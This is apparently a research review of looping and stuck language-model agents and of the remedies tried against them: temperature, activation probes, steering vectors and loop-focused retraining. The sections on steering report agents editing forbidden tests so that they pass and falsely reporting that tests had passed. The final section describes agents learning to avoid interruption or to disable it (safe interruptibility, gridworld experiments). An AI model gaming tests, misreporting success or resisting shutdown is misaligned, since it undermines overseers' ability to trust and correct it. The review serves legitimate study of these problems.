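If $p$ is 0.3, three candidates are enough to make the easy step the most likely choice, because each candidate gets only 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23. At temperature 0, the student then always takes the easy step, although its teacher made progress 70% of the time.

The researchers reproduced this looping in a small model trained on an artificial task. Five paths led from a junction, and only one reached the goal. In the training examples, a walker moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. At temperature 0, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice of path. When the paths were shorter, the right choice was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

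Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In a second version of the task, the model trained on examples that took the five paths at random, and it learned nearly equal probabilities for them. But its slight preferences persisted from one visit to the next, so at temperature 0 it kept returning to the same one or two paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a divisibility problem, where it made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again several times.

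Loops tend to strengthen as they continue. The longer the real models had been repeating themselves, the higher the probability they assigned to the next repetition. In the artificial task, the probability of another repetition rose towards 1 as a loop continued, even when only one training example in a thousand was a pure loop. This suggests that loops are easier to break early, although many agents escape them without help.

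### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

A higher temperature makes less likely steps more common, so the model sometimes leaves the loop by chance. At temperature $T$, a step with probability $p_i$ gets a new probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. At the junction with five paths, for example, the easy step has probability 0.3 and each path has probability 0.14. The table shows how often the model would take each step.

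| Temperature | Easy step | Right path | The four wrong paths together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Extremely high | 17% | 17% | 67% |

The model takes the right path at most 17% of the time at any temperature, whereas the walker in the training examples took it 70% of the time. More randomness makes the model less likely to take the easy step but doesn't help it work out where to go.

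The measured results are consistent with this. Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks that sometimes tried a wrong path and came back. At temperature 1, the model took 67.4 steps on average, 2.74 times the 24.6 a perfect learner would take. It reached the goal within the limit in 72% of cases, while a perfect learner almost always would. Temperature worked much better when the model had only slight false preferences, raising success from 44% to about 99% with walks no longer than the teacher's.

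Raising the temperature counts as an external interruption because it changes neither the weights nor how the model computes its activations. Removing the cause requires changing the training, for example by adding hints at the steps a student finds hard.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, tested the remedy on agents that repeat actions in a loop. They tracked action entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible actions and low when it is nearly certain of one. Entropy began to fall tens or hundreds of turns before an agent started to repeat itself. A monitor can calculate entropy from the model's output probabilities, without access to the activations, and compare recent turns with those of runs that did not loop.

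| Agent's model | Loop rate without help | With adaptive temperature | With a summarised history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Neither adaptive temperature nor summarising the history prevented most of the loops. Adaptive temperature prevented slightly more, but summarising did less harm to the accuracy of strong models. An agent that acts more randomly may stop looping but make more mistakes.

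### A probe for being stuck

A probe is a small classifier that estimates a property of a model's state from its activations. *The Cognitive Companion*, a system from April 2026, uses one to detect when a model is looping, drifting or stuck. It monitors Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers that each compute 2,560 numbers per token. The probe averages each of layer 28's numbers over the last ten tokens, multiplies each average by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. If the probability exceeds 0.55, the harness responds with an ordinary nudge, adding written guidance to the context.

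The probe is attractive for its speed: it added no measurable delay, because the model computes the activations anyway, while asking a language model to review the recent steps added about 11% to the running time.

The evidence that the probe detects anything is thin. *The cognitive companion* trained it on 35 examples, 10 of them stuck or otherwise going wrong. Its best AUROC was 0.840, meaning it ranked a troubled example above a normal one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this was the best result from four layers, and the other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. A second round of data contained only 3 troubled examples among 32, too few for a valid score. The labels also came from Gemma's own reviews of its steps, so the probe was trained to reproduce those reviews, including any mistakes in them.

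The researchers then compared unaided runs with runs that had either the probe or the slower reviewer. They concluded that help was most useful on tasks prone to loops and neutral or harmful on structured ones. The table gives the effect on quality for each task, in units of the typical variation between runs.

| Task | Type | Effect with reviewer | Effect with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Prone to loops | +0.71 | +2.04 |
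| Ship of Theseus | Prone to loops | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Nature of consciousness | Open-ended | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Start-up design | Open-ended | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choice of database | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |

These figures support the conclusion only weakly. The probe helped on one of the two loop-prone tasks, hurt performance on the other, and helped on one of the two structured tasks. Its average effect on structured tasks works out to about +0.37, although the published summary by task type lists 0.00. Each figure comes from three runs per condition, and Gemma graded its own work. In several experiments the system never intervened, yet quality matched or exceeded that of the unaided runs, so chance or biased grading can produce differences without any intervention.

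Very small models may not be able to use such guidance. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the reviewer intervened about once per run, and quality did not improve on any task.

### Detecting a return to an earlier state

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, describe a method that needs no labelled examples. Their system, STARS, looks for moments when a model's activations return to a state they were in before:

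1. At one layer, STARS measures how far the activations move from each token to the next, and notes any unusually large jump.
2. It checks whether the jump reverses the direction of the previous movement.
3. If so, it compares the current activations with those it saved at earlier reversals. A close match suggests a loop.
4. It inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning. After a match, the sentence points out that the reasoning is looping. Otherwise, it prompts the model to check its new direction against the problem.

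The comparison in the third step uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With $h_t$ for the current activations and $h_k$ for each saved set, the recurrence score is

$$\rho_t = \max_k \frac{h_t \cdot h_k}{\lVert h_t \rVert \, \lVert h_k \rVert}$$

The later checks are necessary because a large jump is usually harmless. The researchers read 151 passages around these jumps and found that 72.8% were normal transitions, such as the start of a calculation. The other 27.2% showed hesitation or repeated reconsideration.

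The STARS experiments used single-answer questions, not agent tasks. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of mathematics problems. ConditionedMath changes familiar problems by adding unusual conditions, which models often ignore.

| Method | ConditionedMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48.1% | 39.3% |
| Stop at a jump if the model is confident | 33.1% | 28.7% |
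| Insert a sentence at reversals, without checking for loops | 53.5% | 38.7% |
| STARS | 54.6% | 43.3% |

Stopping hurt performance badly, since a model can be confident and wrong. Checking for loops seems to have helped on AIME, but the set has only 30 problems, and accuracy varied by several points between runs. The exact diagnosis may not matter much, since accuracy on ConditionedMath fell by less than a point, to 53.9%, when the researchers swapped the two sentences so that the model got the wrong one each time. Inserting the same sentences at random moments would show how much the activations contribute, as random takeovers did for LoopRoute.

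Using STARS on an agent would also require care with legitimate repetition such as polling, which may well return the model to nearly the same internal state each time.

### Changing the activations

Steering goes further and changes the activations directly. The usual method takes two sets of text, $D_+$ with some behaviour and $D_-$ without it (or simply all the text), and subtracts the average activations for one from those for the other:

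$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$h(x)$ is the activations at one layer for text $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should encourage the behaviour and a negative one suppress it. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in passages with the behaviour and (1, 1) elsewhere. The vector is (2, 0), and adding half of it to the activations (1, 4) gives (2, 4). The model computes its next token from the altered activations, and its weights stay the same.

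Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied this to backtracking, in which a model abandons its approach and tries another. They collected reasoning on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o mark the passages where the model backtracked. They tested the resulting vectors on 50 new tasks with three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. Adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

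The experiment measured how much of the text showed backtracking, not whether the answers improved, so it is unclear whether this method would free a stuck agent. More backtracking could also make some loops worse. On the divisibility problem, for example, OpenThinker3-1.5B was already starting over repeatedly when it needed a different idea.

A vector that changes a behaviour may be a poor detector of it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculated a backtracking vector from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek had turned into a reasoning model. Adding the vector made the reasoning model write words such as "wait" much more often, but it did not have this effect on the base model. When used as a probe, the vector was active throughout the reasoning, and the model sometimes backtracked when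 it was absent. The researchers suspect it is one of several signals that act together. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though much less than the vector did, so a steering experiment needs a random vector for comparison.

Conversely, researchers can sometimes read a state but not control it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's activations predicted fairly well how settled the model was on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But adding a vector associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, as often as a random vector of the same length. Replacing the activations for 12 whole tokens with those from another run produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases. The tests covered only certain layers and directions, so another vector might have worked.

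### Steering agents that keep failing

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of steering on stuck agents, and it examines what they do after repeated failures. The researchers had three models write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but the outcome was never stated. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the stories where the task went well from the average for those where it went badly, and called the resulting vector "task badness".

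They checked it with a sentence that gave the number of times a fix had failed and the number of seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

The agents then worked on coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict each other. No honest solution can pass, so the right response is to report the contradiction. Many agents edited the tests instead, although their instructions forbade it. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before an agent cheated. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

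On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Subtracting the task badness vector reduced the cheating, but large subtractions had a serious side effect. In the table, a strength of −0.25 means the researchers subtracted a vector a quarter as long as the activations.

| Steering strength | Runs with cheating | Honest runs: replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
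| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the strongest dose, the agent stopped cheating because it no longer registered that the test had failed. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even immediately after a message that it had failed. Its scores also fell by 5.8 points on a test of grade-school mathematics and 3.7 points on a broad test of knowledge. The usual check for harm would have missed the worst effect, the false belief that the test had passed, because the agent succeeded in all 20 runs at this dose on a solvable version of the same task. In that version the test does eventually pass, so the belief becomes true.

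The moderate dose made the agent more honest with no measurable loss of ability, but the agent remained stuck. In runs without cheating, it kept submitting honest fixes until an external limit on submissions ended the run. A useful treatment would lead it to stop and report the contradiction. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes a system with that aim for agents that operate a computer's screen. The system steers the agent towards ending the task only after detecting that an instruction cannot be carried out.

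Subtracting task badness also reduced cheating in other models, from 18.7% to 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems with a forbidden shortcut, and from 42% to 20% for Gemma-4-31B on an impossible task. Steering Gemma made no difference on a business task where the rules left it unclear whether opening a competitor's file was allowed.

Some of the effect is not specific to failure. At a dose of −0.25, a random vector left Qwen's cheating rate unchanged, but a nostalgia vector lowered it from 97% to 83%, and a desperation vector lowered it to 64%. The doses were also about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before an agent cheated, so such natural changes probably explain only part of ordinary cheating.

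The trend in task badness is a better warning signal than its level. In Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the agent went on to cheat. This is a drawback for predicting cheating, but less of one for detecting stuck agents.

Anthropic found a related signal in its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), which discusses the model's system card, a signal for desperation was high when the model was failing a task and had no way forward, and dropped when it found one, even if that was a way to cheat. The paper suggests that the signal may track the situation rather than anything like an emotion. It notes that steering towards desperation and steering away from calm both increased cheating, the first without visible desperation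 in the text and the second with agitated writing, including capital letters and interrupted sentences.

A monitor could use the signal under either interpretation, but it should not treat a drop as a recovery, because the signal alone barely distinguishes successful cheating from solving the problem. In Qwen, task badness fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable task, after the agent tampered with the tests.

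### Steering compared with a written nudge

A limited literature search found no study that compares steering with a written nudge on the same agent tasks. The closest evidence comes from the Qwen agents, which cheated in 97% of runs despite a written instruction not to change the tests. Steering reduced this to 39%. But an instruction at the start of a task is a weaker test of written nudges than a message that arrives after the fifth failure and suggests reporting the problem.

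The tone of a message to a stuck agent may affect how it responds. Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four impossible coding tasks and followed up in eight different tones, with 20 conversations for each tone. When the follow-up applied pressure, the model showed signs of taking a shortcut in 11 of 20 conversations. It was openly honest about the problem more often after a calm message (7 of 20) or a curious one (6 of 20). Each tone also had its own direction in the activations, measured against the calm version. A written message may therefore shift some of the same internal states as steering, though these samples are small.

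A fair comparison could extend *Sentry*'s paired continuations. Researchers would continue each stuck run four times from the same saved state: without help, with a written nudge, with a steering vector and with a random vector. They would have to count false reports of success as well as completed tasks. Otherwise, the strongest steering applied to Qwen would appear to eliminate cheating.

Even if steering worked well, a harness could use it only on models whose activations it can access, and for most commercial models only the makers have that access. Steering also has to be set up separately for each model. *Breaking Bad* used layer 51 in Qwen, 16 in GPT-OSS and 40 in Gemma, and GPT-OSS needed less than half of Qwen's dose. A nudge works on any model that takes text input, and it stays in the trajectory, where a person can later see what the agent was told.

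A nudge can also contain information, such as the plans that stronger models supplied in Patel and colleagues' experiment. A steering vector might make an agent more persistent or more willing to try something else, but it cannot specify which line of code is wrong.

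## Retraining against blocking on the same tasks

Researchers have compared external remedies more directly with retraining than with steering. *DeLoop*, from October 2026, uses the same 300 tasks to test a harness that blocks repeated calls, a model retrained to avoid them, and the two together. The tasks come from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into small environments an agent explores through tool calls, such as the grid of servers where an agent kept running the same search. The main agent ran on Qwen3-8B and had at most 30 turns per task.

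### Why the agent repeats itself

As in the server example, a step counts as a loop if both the call and its result exactly match an earlier step in the same run. With $a_t$ for the call at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation and $\kappa$ for a function that removes differences in formatting,

$$\text{step } t \text{ loops} \iff (\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \text{ for some } i < t$$

A repeated call counts as a loop whether the earlier call was one step back or twenty. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one loop, so a single repeat is enough for a run to count. The OpenHands detector requires four.

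Many of the loops came from summarising the history. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the task and the six most recent messages and had the model summarise everything in between. This raised the loop rate from 29.0% to 57.3%, and a limit of 2,048 tokens raised it to 64.7%. Larger models had the same problem. On tasks long enough to need a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with its full history and in 61.9% with summaries.

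To find out why, the researchers took 300 histories that the harness had already summarised, each ending just before the agent's next action. They sampled that action eight times with the record of the latest completed call and eight times without it. The model immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. If nothing in the context shows that the agent has already searched row 3, doing so looks like a sensible next step.

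Better summaries helped less than this result suggests. Summaries that explicitly listed past actions still left loop rates between 52.0% and 62.7%. In 25.2% of the runs with standard summaries, the agent repeated a call even though the verbatim record of that call was still in its context. Lost records therefore explain most of the increase, but not the loops that occur with the record still in context.

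### Turning a loop into a training example

This is why the researchers retrained the model. Their method takes both the bad action and a better one from the agent's own run:

1. A program finds a looping action and labels it "rejected".
2. It finds the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call, and labels it "chosen".
3. It attaches both to the history from just before the loop, as two possible responses to the same situation.

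In the server task, the rejected action searches again from row 3, column 0. The chosen action marks the server at row 3, column 0 as visited, which the agent did later in the run. By the second rule, every step between the two was a loop or another try at the same call. The agent therefore had little new information when it marked the server, and could probably have marked it earlier.

The program works without information about whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs came from runs that failed. An agent can get out of a loop correctly and still give the wrong final answer.

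The training itself uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to teach a model to prefer one response to another. For a history $x$, a chosen action $y^+$ and a rejected action $y^-$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

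Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of marking the server and halves the probability of searching again, the loss falls to 0.66.

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and looping actions, so training can also reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the looping action's log-probability falls further. This happened in one training run, where the average log-probability of the chosen actions fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the looping actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6.

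Retraining mainly taught the model what not to do. At 250 points where an agent had looped, the original model repeated the looping action 15.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the retrained model. Both took the recorded way out of the loop about 20% of the time. The biggest change was that the retrained model ended the task with an answer in 24.0% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the original.

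### What each remedy changed

The blocker compares each proposed call with all the earlier ones. If it finds a match, it returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call.

| | Tasks with a proposed repeat | Tasks with an executed loop | Steps per task | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 69.8% | 57.3% | 15.00 | 23,900 | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 71.3% | 5.7% | 14.71 | 24,900 | 25.3% |
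| Retraining | 13.6% | 6.1% | 4.67 | 12,700 | 25.9% |
| Both | 13.7% | 1.3% | 4.84 | 12,800 | 27.7% |

A proposed repeat is any call the agent proposes that it has already run. A repeat is not always a loop, because the result might have changed, so the values in the first column are higher than those in the second even without a remedy.

Blocking and retraining left almost the same share of tasks with executed loops. The blocker had no visible effect on what the model proposed. The model still wrote out every refused call in full, so the agent saved neither steps nor tokens. Retraining removed most of the proposed loops, which cut the number of steps by two thirds. A blocker is enough, and needs no training, if the main worry is what a repeated call does, such as charging a customer twice, but it barely reduces the cost of running the model.

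Combining retraining with blocking gave the fewest executed loops and the most solved tasks. It solved only about five more tasks in 300 than retraining alone, in a single run, so the difference could easily be chance.

*DeLoop* also reports a 46.7% loop rate for the blocker when refused calls are counted as loops, whereas the 5.7% rate counts only calls that ran. Even 46.7% is well below the 71.3% of tasks in which the agent proposed a repeat. One possible reason is that the warning changes the text of the result, so a refused call would exactly match an earlier step only from its second refusal on.

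A blocker of this kind also can't determine whether a repeated call would return something new without running it, a weakness that CodeGym doesn't expose. An agent polling a build would keep getting the old "still running" result and never find out that the build had finished. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a customer-support agent in live use whose harness has a more lenient rule, allowing the same call twice and refusing the third. The team also retrained the agent's model with a reward that shrinks when a run gets too long. In a randomised test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for an older scripted bot, but the test doesn't show how much the blocking rule contributed.

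### Nudges, reflection and random training pairs

The researchers tried several other external remedies on the CodeGym agent, each in a single run.

| Remedy | Loop rate | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| Have the model criticise itself when stuck | 55.3% | 14.62 | 24.3% |
| Send a reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 14.85 | 23.7% |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 13.08 | 21.7% |
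| Raise the temperature from 0 to 0.7 | 63.3% | 16.99 | 29.3% |

The loop rate is biased against the three remedies that wait for a stuck detector, because the agent has usually looped by the time the detector responds, and the run then counts as a loop whatever happens next. The number of steps is a fairer measure, but reflection and reminders hardly changed that either. The model also critiqued its own work, and in the coding experiments by Patel and colleagues, a model gained little from its own advice.

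The higher temperature led to more loops but also more solved tasks, so reducing loops is evidently not the same as improving results, at least for a model this small.

To check whether retraining worked just because it gave the model more practice with its own runs, the researchers trained another copy on pairs of random actions from the agent's runs, chosen without regard to loops. On a separate set of 128 tasks, this copy's loop rate was 69.5%, slightly above the original model's 66.1%. About the same amount of training on real loop pairs reduced the rate to 9.4%.

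The chosen action matters too. When each looping action was paired with a random action from the same history instead of the chosen one, 41.9% of runs still looped, compared with 5.7% for the original pairs. Training the model only to imitate the chosen actions, without rejecting the loops, left the rate at 37.7%.

### Looping less by doing less

An agent that gives up after two steps has little chance to repeat itself. *DeLoop* includes a short proof of how far this can go. Suppose a summary has lost so much detail that every action the agent takes has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a loop, and the model cannot tell which actions those are. If the agent makes at most $\varepsilon$ looping actions per task on average, then the average number of actions $W$ it takes after the first summary satisfies

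$$E[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

The reason is simple: $W$ actions, each with at least a chance $\delta$ of looping, produce at least $\delta E[W]$ loops on average. With $\delta = 0.2$, an agent that makes no more than half a looping action per task can take at most 2.5 actions. A model that can't recognise its repeats can therefore loop less only by acting less. (The count leaves out general observations and the final answer.)

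Some training settings seem to have pushed the model in this direction. A model trained with a higher learning rate would look better by loop rate alone, which fell to 0.7%, but it took only 1.60 steps per task and solved just 19.3% of tasks.

The main version takes far fewer actions than the original, so part of its low loop rate must come from shorter runs. But it also loops less at the same point in a run. Among runs that reached steps 5 to 9, looping actions fell from 22.3% of steps to 4.1%. At steps 10 to 14, they fell from 32.8% to 7.0%. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the share with a loop fell from 69.1% to 29.2%, a smaller drop than the overall one from 57.3% to 6.1%.

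Stopping early did not measurably reduce accuracy. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the retrained agent answered within four steps on average. It was right in 30.1% of its runs on those tasks, after an average of 2.7 steps, and the original model was right equally often after an average of 13.0. Some of the quick answers may be guesses, since a task can end with an answer as short as "1".

### Where retraining helped less

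For Qwen3-8B, removing nearly all the loops hardly changed the number of tasks it solved. Larger models gained more.

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after | Tasks solved by the original model with its full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 46.7% |

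With retraining, the larger models recovered most of the performance they had lost to summarising. The smallest model probably had other problems, since in a separate set of runs it failed 68% of the time even when it didn't loop. In the last column, keeping the full history did better than retraining at every model size. If a harness summarises earlier than it needs to, summarising later could be the first fix, although the longest tasks will always outgrow the context.

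Adding 4,635 pairs from household and terminal tasks raised Qwen3-8B's success on CodeGym to 30.3%, with a loop rate of 10.1%. When the researchers tested this broader version in four other environments, it looped less in all of them. Success rose slightly in two but fell slightly in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps (from 7.0% to 5.8%), and ScienceWorld, a set of text-based school science experiments (from 3.5% to 1.5%). The original model solved so few tasks in these two environments that the declines may mean little, but they provide no evidence of a benefit.

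Retraining also reduced repeats that were worth making. The researchers collected 80 moments when an earlier call had already returned a different result, so trying it again was reasonable. The original model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples and the retrained one in 36.1%, a fall of about a third. At moments when repeating would be a loop, the rate halved, from 16.5% to 8.3%. The retrained model distinguishes the two situations, but imperfectly. Losing useful repeats could matter more for an agent that has to poll a slow server than it did on CodeGym.

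### Training agents to recover from other mistakes

The method behind *DeLoop* works because loops are easy to recognise. Training an agent to repair most other mistakes, which are harder to recognise, requires both another way to find them and a source of better actions.

Ordinary training on successful runs provides neither, and it can even make a model worse at noticing errors. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) showed models two consecutive phone screens and asked whether an action had achieved its purpose. InternVL2.5-8B recognised 51% of the failed actions. After standard training on screen-reading tasks, it recognised only 22% of them and approved 94% of the successful ones, so it was now approving most actions, whether or not they had worked. When the same training also included examples of failed actions, the model recognised 94% of failures.

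Wu and colleagues first constructed mistakes from successful recordings to teach an agent what to do after an error. A language model rewrote the goal so that a correct step became a wrong one, then wrote a response in which the agent notices the error, goes back and tries something else. Later, the agent practised on live phone apps, and the system added corrections at the first wrong step of each failed run. On the harder tasks, the success rate was 14.58% with neither the constructed mistakes nor the live corrections, 23.61% with the constructed mistakes alone and 34.72% with both.

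*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took its examples of mistakes from the agent's own failures. The method explores many branches of a task and scores how each one ends. It then asks the model to find the first error in a failed branch. It cuts the branch there, inserts a sentence of reflection, and attaches a better branch that started from the same point. After three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.71 across shopping, science and crafting tasks, compared with 65.12 for a method that only contrasts good runs with bad ones.

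The difference was much larger when the agents had to continue from the middle of a failed run. Spliced training then gave an average score of 46.75, compared with 13.08 for the contrasting method and 10.84 for training only on the agent's own perfect runs. Attaching the better branch at the end of the failed run, instead of at the first error, lowered the spliced-training score to 35.67. Agents trained on the spliced runs also repeated sequences of actions less often than those trained on perfect runs.

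The spliced runs are partly fictional, because the observations in the better branch come from a run in which the mistake never happened. If the mistake used up the only iron bar, the crafting steps that follow would fail in practice. Splicing also needs a score for every finished run, but loop pairs do not. In a small comparison with 1,000 examples per method, *DeLoop* reports a loop rate of 45.1% for loop pairs and 52.3% for splicing. But *DeLoop* adapted only the splicing idea, and Yuan and colleagues trained on many more examples.

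Wu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both aim to have the agent correct an error soon after making it. Hu and colleagues built training examples for a harder case, because their agents often failed to notice a mistake for many steps. They returned the model to a point up to 25 steps after a real mistake and gave it a hint about what had gone wrong. If it then finished the task, they removed the hint and trained the model on the rest. If it could not, a stronger model supplied the continuation. On new tasks, the trained model noticed 35.2% of the hidden errors, up from 19.9%. It also did better on tasks it started from scratch, so the training seems to have improved its general skill as well as its ability to recover.

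Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, come closest to separating the two. They saved the state of the machine after each failed run by Qwen3.5-9B on terminal tasks. A stronger model continued from there, and Qwen learned from its successful repairs. The researchers discarded any repair in which the stronger model itself kept repeating a failed command. Qwen then practised on its own failures by reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts from each saved state. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$ from the task's checker, and training strengthens or weakens its actions according to

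$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so useful training states must be bad enough to need repair but still recoverable.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model solved 20.2% of tasks. Learning from the stronger model's repairs raised this to 25.8%, and practising on its own failures raised it to 34.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts every attempt from a clean state, reached 28.0%. Practising on failures beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only about six tasks, but the difference suggests that practising recovery itself helps.

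During this practice, the model received a message that its previous attempt had failed. An agent in the middle of a real task usually gets no such message, which may be one reason recovery remained difficult. The trained model recovered more often than the others from all five kinds of error that Xie and colleagues examined, but its recovery rate was no more than 32% for any kind except misused commands.

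## Long-run effects on what an agent learns and pursues

When a harness interrupts an agent in ordinary use, the agent's weights don't change. The errors that Wu and colleagues caused by cutting into a model's reasoning, for example, affected only the problem the model was working on. But an agent that is still in training may learn from its interruptions, and it could learn to avoid them. Some researchers argue that retraining an agent to notice when it is stuck has a different long-run risk, which is that the agent may come to reconsider its goals as well as its methods.

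### When interruptions become part of the task

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that uses reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the walk, a trip outside is worth 0.5 points on average. The robot therefore learns to stay inside and sort, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

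That robot only neglects a job. The more serious worry is that an agent will learn to disable its off switch, which would follow from four premises:

1. The agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.
2. An interruption costs it reward that it would otherwise have collected.
3. Its learning rule blames that loss on the choices that led to the interruption.
4. The agent has some way of making interruptions less likely.

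Yudkowsky (2017) states the aim in *Interruptibility* as an agent that does not learn to avoid future interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong also want the agent not to learn to seek interruptions, and to end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in its environment. When the operator presses the interrupt button, the agent follows fixed instructions, such as to stand still. Whether it then learns to avoid the button depends on the learning rule.

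### Two learning rules, one interruption

An example adapted from one of their proofs shows the difference. In room 1, a robot can do a job worth 0.9 points and stay there, or a job worth 1 point that takes it to room 2. In room 2 it earns another point and returns to room 1, but on half of its visits an operator interrupts and sends it back without that point. A point's value halves with each step the robot has to wait for it.

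Without interruptions, moving between the rooms is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in room 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With interruptions, moving is worth about 1.67, so staying is worth more.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning rules. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target made up of the reward $r$ and the value of what comes next, discounted by $\gamma$ (0.5 here):

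$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning, an off-policy rule, uses the best action available in the next state $s'$, whether or not the robot took it. Sarsa, an on-policy rule, uses the action the robot took, even if the operator forced that action. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe-Sarsa, instead draws the next action from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had interfered.

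| Learning rule | Learned value of moving | Learned value of staying | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 1.9 | Moves |
| Sarsa | 1.7 | 1.8 | Stays, and avoids the operator |
| Safe-Sarsa | 2.0 | 1.9 | Moves |

(Staying is worth 1.9 in two of the rows because the robot can stay once and move afterwards.)

As long as the operator keeps interrupting, the robots that ignore the interruptions collect about 1.67 points, compared with 1.8 for the Sarsa robot. A developer who wants a safely interruptible agent has to accept this lower score.

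In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the theory with two larger learning systems in a simulated warehouse. To reach its goal, the agent had to cross a cell where it had a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run, and it lost a point at every step. Pressing a button off the direct path turned off the interruptions. A2C, an on-policy system, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy system, ignored the interruptions.

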